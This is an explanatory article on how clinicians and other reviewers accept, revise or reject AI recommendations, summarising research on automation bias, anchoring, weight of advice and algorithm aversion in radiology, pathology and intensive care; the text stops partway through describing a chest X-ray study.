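# When human reviewers should accept, revise or reject AI recommendations

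## What does a reviewer of AI recommendations decide?

An AI recommendation is a finding, an action or a piece of text that an automated system proposes to a person who can still change it. That person is the reviewer, who decides whether to accept, revise or reject it. The reviewer is usually a doctor or a nurse in a hospital, and may be a pilot or an engineer in other safety-critical work.

An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, uses this case to show that either accepting or overriding the flag can harm the patient. Accepting it could lead to unnecessary care that may do harm. Overriding it means reassuring the patient and documenting why there will be no biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer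 is then diagnosed late, and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

According to Miragaya in a bulletin for patients, only about 5% of thyroid nodules are cancerous, and the biopsy is a small procedure. A doctor draws out cells through a very thin needle, and the patient usually goes home or back to work. Even so, a clinic that biopsied every flagged nodule could put many people with harmless lumps through the procedure, and an unclear result can lead to surgery.

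A doctor can also suspect cancer when the tool classifies a nodule as benign. *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, a surgeon's review, includes a trial of S-Detect, a commercial ultrasound tool that predates the current generation of AI. The tool identified benign nodules such as cysts every time, but identified papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, in only 15% of cases. The 20 users, from medical students to experienced ultrasound trainees, gave the right advice on biopsy 69% of the time both with and without the tool. The trial had only five patients, so the percentages are rough.

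### Accept, revise, reject

A reviewer who accepts a recommendation uses it unchanged, one who revises it changes it before using it, and one who rejects it sets it aside and makes their own decision. Any decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, whether or not it is correct. For example, an endocrinologist who dismisses a tool's cancer flag on a nodule has overridden the tool whether the nodule is a cyst or a cancer.

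Not every output allows all three responses. The thyroid tool assigns the nodule to one of a few categories. When there are only two categories, revising the label amounts to rejecting it. A risk score is a number, such as a patient's chance of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. A reviewer could in principle correct the number, but can also leave it on the record and give it less weight, or none, in the decision about the operation. That makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether the reviewer accepted the score.

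A reviewer has to respond to or dismiss an alert, such as a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). When the system raises no alert, the reviewer has nothing to approve, but carrying on as before is a way of accepting that result.

Revision is especially useful for treatment proposals and drafted texts. A doctor can keep the proposed drug but lower the dose, or keep the drafted letter but correct the patient's history in it.

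US guidance uses much the same wording. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for clinicians the agency does not regulate as a medical device. It uses the phrase "reviewed, revised, and finalized" for a treatment plan, a drafted report summary or a list of possible diagnoses. It uses "reviewed and acted upon" for software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a single care pathway, and only "reviewed" for a transplant risk estimate.

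One patient's care can involve all of these within a few days. Biro and Salvador (2025), in *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), imagine a 30-year-old man whose smartwatch warns him of a possible heart rhythm disorder. His doctor answers his message with an AI-generated reply, then reads an AI summary of his records, which highlights that he used to smoke. Partly because of this material, the doctor orders a CT scan. An algorithm finds scarring in the heart on the scan, and the doctor asks a language model how the finding affects the choice between drugs and ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue. If the summary is wrong about the smoking and the doctor doesn't correct it, the doctor will be relying on that mistake when deciding whether to order the scan.

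Researchers have studied some of these decisions far more than others. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They found that the experiments' measures mostly suit tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting, but generated text often has no single right answer. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people, so much of the evidence below on acceptance and rejection comes from people who were not doing their own jobs.

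### Four outcomes and two errors

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer follows it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each occurred. In the experiment, 240 adults in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers or professional appraisers. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. One group of 60 saw only the overall verdict. Another group of 60 also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with a written explanation.

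| Outcome | What it would mean for the thyroid nodule | Share of decisions, verdict only | Share of decisions, fullest display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right acceptance: the AI is right and the reviewer follows it | The biopsy finds a cancer | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Wrong override: the AI is right and the reviewer departs from it | The doctor misses a cancer | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Wrong acceptance: the AI is wrong and the reviewer follows it | The patient has a biopsy for a harmless cyst | 14.1% | 16.1% |
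| Right override: the AI is wrong and the reviewer departs from it | The patient avoids a needless biopsy | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Wrong acceptances are the typical mistake of overreliance, and wrong overrides of underreliance. The fuller display reduced wrong overrides but increased wrong acceptances. Total accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mainly because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. When the AI was wrong, the share of cases that people corrected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Correction rates did not differ reliably across the study's four groups, but when Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups by whether people saw the separate verdicts, the rate fell significantly, from 41.9% to 35.8%.

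Suppose a hospital tells its staff to follow an AI more often, without telling them when. If the AI is right in 75 cases out of 100 and staff follow it in an extra 10 cases per 100, regardless of whether it is right, they will make about 7.5 fewer wrong overrides and 2.5 more wrong acceptances. The used-car figures are close to that pattern. People followed the advice in about 9 more cases per 100, with 7.2 fewer wrong overrides and 2.0 more wrong acceptances. Telling staff to be more sceptical of every recommendation has the reverse effect, and with this AI it adds three wrong overrides for every wrong acceptance it prevents. That may still be worthwhile where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong override, but accuracy figures won't show this because they count both errors the same.

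A rule to accept every recommendation prevents wrong overrides but lets every AI error through, so reviewers are exactly as accurate as the AI. In the used-car study that would have been 75%, more than any of the groups achieved. When people override some recommendations, their accuracy depends heavily on which ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. They score 100% if they override exactly the wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only correct ones. If they instead follow the AI nine times in ten, on a task with two possible answers, the range shrinks to between about 57% and 77%. A blanket rule can change how often people follow the AI, but they reach the top of the range only through discrimination, the ability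 to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

Many researchers diagnose overreliance by counting wrong acceptances, which can mislead them. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree in 100 cases, the tool is right in 70 and the doctor in 30, and nothing about the cases shows who is right. The best the doctor can do is side with the tool every time and be right 70 times. A doctor who sides with it in 80 cases, chosen roughly at random, will be right about 62 times, with 24 wrong acceptances and 14 wrong overrides. Someone judging by those errors would conclude that this doctor trusts the tool too much, even though the doctor would be right more often by trusting it more.

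Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in the way researchers interpreted earlier experiments, and proposed definitions that avoid it. They look only at cases where the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation differ. The level of reliance is the probability that the final decision sides with the AI in those cases:

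$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own. Overreliance means siding with the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would, and underreliance means doing so less often. Guo and colleagues measure poor discrimination separately, as the loss that remains when someone sides with the AI at a given rate but picks the wrong cases. The distinction has practical consequences, because telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may correct their overall level of trust and still leave them unable to spot its errors.

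One bad result is weak evidence that a reviewer decided badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging a person's reliance on AI by its outcome from judging it by their strategy. The strategy is good if the person deferred to whichever of the two, themselves or the AI, could be expected to do better. An endocrinologist who overrides a tool with a poor record on cysts may have decided well even if the nodule turns out to be malignant.

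The definitions also need a first judgement to compare with, and reviewers do not always form one. If a doctor and a tool agree, the decision does not show whether the doctor relied on the tool or would have decided the same way without it, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out of its measure of reliance. The used-car buyers did not record their own view before seeing the advice, so some of their "acceptances" were surely just agreement. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 dealt with this problem by asking for a decision both before and after the advice.

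### From decision-maker to reviewer

Biro and Salvador describe how AI changes clinicians' work in a brief published by AHRQ. The brief is not an official position of the agency. Instead of working out a diagnosis or writing a message from scratch, the clinician receives one from an AI and decides whether to accept, reject or revise it. Biro and Salvador call this a move "from decision-maker to AI reviewer" and call the clinician the "final filter". They compare clinicians to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, whose work shifted from flying by hand to monitoring an autopilot and stepping in when needed.

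Human review is meant to combine the machine's speed with a clinician's judgement and knowledge of the patient. This assumes that people review well and consistently, and Biro and Salvador warn that they do not always. Reviewers may stay too close to an answer they saw first (anchoring), or follow an automated system with too little regard for contrary evidence (automation bias). Clinicians who trust the AI too readily save the most effort but catch the fewest mistakes, while those who recheck everything may lose the time the tool was meant to save. Toro-Tobon argues that hospitals cannot rely on clinicians as the failsafe at all.

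Toro-Tobon notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before putting them into effect. Sign-off is the recorded approval that a recommendation needs before it can take effect. The term already appears in a framework for dentists in *News and views*, in which a clinician supervises and validates AI outputs and ultimately signs them off.

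A sign-off rule specifies who must approve a recommendation, but not the default, which is what happens to the recommendation unless the reviewer finds a specific reason to depart from it. For example, two clinics could both require a doctor's signature on every AI-drafted reply to a patient, and their records would look identical even if their defaults differed. In one clinic, doctors sign unless they notice something wrong. In the other, doctors first work out what they would tell the patient and use the draft only if it fits.

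The FDA wants the second kind of default for software that it leaves outside device regulation. Clinicians must be able to examine the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they rely primarily on their own judgement. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify for this exemption, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to do this. The thyroid tool would not qualify either, because software that analyses medical images counts as a device.

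Working conditions can make the default in practice differ from the official one. In the thyroid case, a doctor who overrides the flag has to document and justify the decision, while Toro-Tobon mentions no such requirement for a doctor who accepts it. Late in a busy clinic, a doctor therefore has a reason unrelated to the nodule to order the biopsy, which is to avoid the extra paperwork.

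## How does seeing a recommendation pull a reviewer towards it?

When rejecting a recommendation means extra paperwork, a doctor has a reason to accept it that is unrelated to the patient. Even without such a reason, a doctor can end up closer to the AI's answer than the evidence warrants, because people judge a case differently once they have seen an answer to it. This happens in several ways, and more than one can affect the same decision.

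### Anchoring, automation bias, complacency and confirmation

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. People start from a number they have seen and adjust it using what they know, but they tend to adjust too little, even when the number is irrelevant. Suppose a pathologist working without help would estimate that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. After seeing an AI estimate of 60%, the pathologist may decide that 60% is too high but settle on 45%, which is halfway between the two estimates.

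Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation, for example by ordering a biopsy for a nodule that otherwise looks like a harmless cyst, or by sending an AI-drafted message with a mistake in it. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people made both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. Incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection, an older technology that marks suspicious spots on scans, also led readers to miss cancers that they had found when reading alone, according to earlier research summarized in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

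Complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable in the past. If a tool misses an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in one scan out of 500, a radiologist who searches every scan again will find nothing new 499 times, and searching less carefully will seem to make no difference. Radiologists in a study by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, remarked that having the software encourages complacency. Many of them also assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and worried little about any it might miss.

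A reviewer may also take a recommendation as confirming what they already suspected. An endocrinologist who thinks a nodule looks malignant and then sees a cancer flag may stop looking for signs that it is benign, even though the doctor and the tool may have misread the same shadow on the image. When the AI disagrees, the same habit makes the reviewer less likely to accept its recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right.

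These mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one aspect of automation bias and use a single measure of reliance for both.

### How far a recommendation moves an estimate

For numerical judgements, researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

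If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and ends at 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the AI's.

Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. If the advice is about as good as a person's own estimate and independent of it, averaging the two is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the rational weight for such advice is about 0.5, while the weight people actually give to advice is about 0.3. In an earlier study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI, the average weight was 0.54. Whether that was too high depends on how good the AI was, which the weight doesn't measure.

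The weight of advice formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. It gives a value below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. Many researchers clip these values to 0 or 1, which can hide strong reactions. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant based on absolute distances, which always stays between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the change. For example, a pathologist who goes from 40% down to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has a weight of advice of −0.5, but the variant gives 0.25, as if the pathologist had partly followed the AI.

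In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points, so the pull towards the AI's estimates was useful overall.

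The AI was less useful for deciding whether a sample was suitable for direct DNA sequencing, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, experts moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. But the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and so could not have caused this error. The rate must have been higher among experts who were right at first and then saw a wrong recommendation.

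The pull may also have been weaker than these figures suggest. Experts who look at the same image twice give somewhat different answers, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary inconsistency. The AI's estimate and a fresh look at the image also both track the true share of tumour cells, which inflates the AI's apparent weight. Still, the experts moved towards the AI even where following it made their estimates worse, and a fresh look alone would not easily explain that.

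### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

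| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but almost none when it was right. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

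The table compares different mammograms, and no radiologist read them without suggestions. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, and the radiologists also lacked the help a right suggestion would have given. Those two differences probably don't explain the whole fall from 80% to 20%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall the wrong suggestions caused.

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by having each radiologist read the same brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, looked for aneurysms in 20 scans, half of which contained a false alarm from a commercial AI. Without the AI, the inexperienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the falsely flagged spot was not an aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI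 scan 21 times instead of 9. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the AI.

With the same AI's help, the inexperienced readers detected 100% of real aneurysms, up from 69%. Those who followed its recommendations also ordered more needless scans. The more experienced readers' detection and false alarm rates did not change significantly. Each group had three readers, so one unusually trusting or sceptical radiologist could have shifted these numbers considerably.

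### The trial of AI-trained physicians

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who know how language models fail resist bad advice from them (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For 22 physicians, the recommendations had no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

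Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

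The trial can't show how much of this gap was harm, because no group worked without AI. The gap combines the damage from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Both groups received good advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the physicians shown planted errors must have averaged about 62%, against 85% for the control group. If physicians without AI would have scored 80% on those three cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 18 points, and the missing good advice accounts for the other 5. If they would have scored 65%, the bad advice lowered scores by only about 3 points, and the other 20 reflect help that the control group received.

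The comparison is still useful to a hospital because it shows what happens to doctors' diagnoses when an AI they use gets worse. It also shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias, but it can't show whether the training helped, because all of them were trained. The same group has since tested a nudge against this bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians.

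Studies that include unaided decisions suggest that wrong advice makes decisions worse. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with inaccurate AI predictions. When the researchers withheld the inaccurate predictions, accuracy recovered only to 55% and false negatives increased, so an AI that gives no prediction when it is likely to be wrong may still affect decisions. The confidence intervals are wide, but the fall from 62% to 50% was statistically significant. A 2017 meta-analysis of older systems by Lyell and Coiera, which Rosbach and colleagues cite, found that incorrect decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

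Wrong information from any source, such as a colleague's mistaken opinion or an error in a textbook, might also have lowered the physicians' scores. If so, the Qazi result is not specific to automation. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this objection. People wrote all the advice in that experiment, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* recounts that inaccurate advice made physicians significantly less accurate whatever its supposed source.

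The objection is a good argument against the name "automation bias". The Qazi trial would have needed a group that received the same errors from a human source to show that physicians defer to machines in particular. Teaching doctors to be wary of machines will also do little if they believe plausible advice from any source. But the errors are no less dangerous if the objection is right, because an AI can repeat one mistake to every doctor who uses it, while a colleague gives an opinion on only a few cases.

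In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, including the mammography experiment and the Qazi trial. Sánchez concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right. Wrong advice can clearly mislead experts, but we can't assume that a hospital would see the same 14-point loss as the Qazi trial.

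### Noticing a bad recommendation and stopping it

Physicians did better in a simulated intensive care unit. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 physicians in a room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and then chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were dangerous because the doses were far too high or too low.

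The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (all but about 13 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The study's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts physicians who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion. A senior opinion would probably have prevented the harm, but nobody tested this.

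The 19 physicians whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI's screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Physicians can therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still let it influence the dose they prescribe.

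Several features of the simulation made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians chose a dose before seeing the AI's, had no time pressure, and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively on patients.

Clinicians accepted less obvious errors far more often in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026). In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each read 21 short written cases, 10 with a correct recommendation and 11 with an incorrect one. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct. They trusted the incorrect recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, yet accepted half of them (374 of 748). They rejected 16.5% of the correct ones if 26 missing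 answers are counted as rejections, and 13.2% if those answers are excluded.

So lower trust went together with frequent acceptance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude, and point out that the wish to save time or effort also affects whether people act on advice. A nurse can doubt a recommendation and still accept it because checking would take too long or because no better answer comes to mind. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust in an AI will therefore not learn how often they accept its errors.

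The pilot's result is an average over many people and cases, so it does not show that individual participants spotted an error and accepted it anyway. The correct and incorrect recommendations belonged to different cases, which may have differed in other ways. Participants came from an online panel, and nobody checked their credentials. Most were nurses, whose usual work is not approving diagnoses.

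Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would correct an AI after watching its predictions fail. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug had the same effect on both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

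In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100 for both the "high" and "low" groups. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. They also rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Only this experiment included the reliability question, so the finding that physicians still considered the AI reliable applies to these 105, not all 223.

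The physicians made the labels look right by following them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover and only 48% of the "low" ones, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To notice this, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. The average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

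This can't be the whole explanation, because the error persisted in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug and recovery rates no longer favoured the "high" group. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The effect was large and appeared in both experiments, as it had in an earlier study with lay people. But the task was artificial. Physicians knew nothing about the made-up disease apart from the labels and the recoveries, and might reasonably have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. That assumption can justify following the labels at first, but it is a weaker justification for the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

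### What makes the pull stronger

Inexperience is the factor most consistently linked to being pulled towards a recommendation. Less experienced radiologists were more susceptible to wrong suggestions on mammograms and to false alarms on brain scans. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of professional experience. These experts also felt more confident with the AI than without it, and relied on it more when they felt more confident in their assisted estimates. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they have resisted the AI.

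*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in decision switching, in which people change a diagnosis after seeing new information. The study used data collected in 2021 and an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged the images first, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw its diagnosis. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

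When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. When it was right, the students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7. This suggests that the radiographers were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more reluctant to change their answers. However, while the difference in switching between the groups was statistically significant, the differences in accuracy were not. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones.

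The intensive-care simulation is a partial exception. Junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, but with 38 people that difference is too small to mean much. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. Inexperienced reviewers may do less harm where they can easily ask someone senior.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a 10-second countdown for half of the images. In their model, the weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. Experts switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 assessments under each condition, but the average error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points with the countdown. That comparison rests on only 19 cases per condition, and a countdown is quite different from having a long list of patients waiting. Earlier research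 on time pressure is mixed. In the nurse-dominant pilot, people with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of incorrect recommendations and people without a limit accepted 49.5%, but the two groups also saw different cases.

Recommendations that are hard to check should pull reviewers more strongly, since reviewers have little other information to rely on. Earlier research links automation bias to how complex the checking is, and the newer studies are consistent with this without testing it directly. Physicians caught most of the extreme doses in intensive care, while the nurses and physicians in the pilot accepted half of the plausible but wrong diagnoses. When the pilot's participants found a case difficult, their trust ratings also differed less between correct and incorrect recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues treat that result as a hypothesis for further study.

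*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Physicians did too, especially when they first read an explanation from a language model.

How often the AI is wrong probably matters most for complacency, but we can learn little about it from these experiments. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms, a third of the intensive-care cases and 52% of the cases in the nurse-dominant pilot. Reviewers have much less reason to stay alert when a tool errs only once in several hundred cases, and they may then miss a larger share of its errors than participants did in any of these studies.

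## Why do reviewers also reject recommendations that are right?

Reviewers who accept bad recommendations also reject good ones. The nurses and physicians in the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues did both, and some specialists reject good recommendations far more often. Reviewers sometimes do this because they dislike taking advice from a machine, which is the usual explanation. But people also discount advice from other people, and a reviewer who has no bias against the AI can still misjudge how much its answer adds to what they already know.

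### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied it in five experiments with simple statistical models. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. They could stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on the model's. Before choosing, some saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither.

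People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast more accurately than they did. In this task people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and seeing its results still made them less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

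For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector. One said that a person's mistake usually has some explanation, such as a lack of care, while an algorithm's is harder to explain. Reviewers may therefore reject correct recommendations because they have no idea when to expect the next mistake.

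Some specialists also hold AI to a standard that would rule out a tool more accurate than most of their colleagues. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of 122 Australian dermatologists, 52% wanted any AI used for diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist.

Other experiments found that people preferred algorithms to human advisers rather than being averse to them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people the same advice but varied who or what it was said to come from. When people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, they weighted the advice at 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. They also favoured the algorithm when forecasting songs' chart positions and even when predicting romantic attraction. Researchers who study judgement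 had expected people to favour the human advice.

The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results liked it at least as much as the human forecaster. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and think less of them after seeing errors, though sometimes only slightly less. Choudhury's participants saw the AI fail in more than half of their cases, but their trust fell by only about 0.03 points per case on a seven-point scale, and only in one of the two sets of cases.

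People are also more willing to choose an algorithm over someone else's judgement than over their own. When Logg and colleagues let people base a bonus on either an algorithm's estimate or another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Experts rely even more on their own judgement. In the same series of experiments, 70 US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of 301 lay people, who gave it more weight.

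Specialists who review AI recommendations are experts, compare the AI with their own judgement and see some of its mistakes, so all of these results suggest that they will underuse it. Letting them revise its recommendations may help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

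Even people who favour algorithms use too little of their advice. Logg and colleagues told one group that their advice came from a single person, and another that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice would have been about 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm, but people gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but the weight they gave it was further below the best one.

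### An AI that beat most radiologists and did not help them

The most detailed evidence on how experts combine an AI's judgement with their own comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The August 2026 version revises a 2023 working paper. The experiment used CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that reads chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of 14 possible findings. It is therefore better evidence about how radiologists use a second opinion than about what AI can do now.

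The 227 radiologists read X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had received. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various findings and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some read the same X-rays with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its answer changed a radiologist's view of the same patient.

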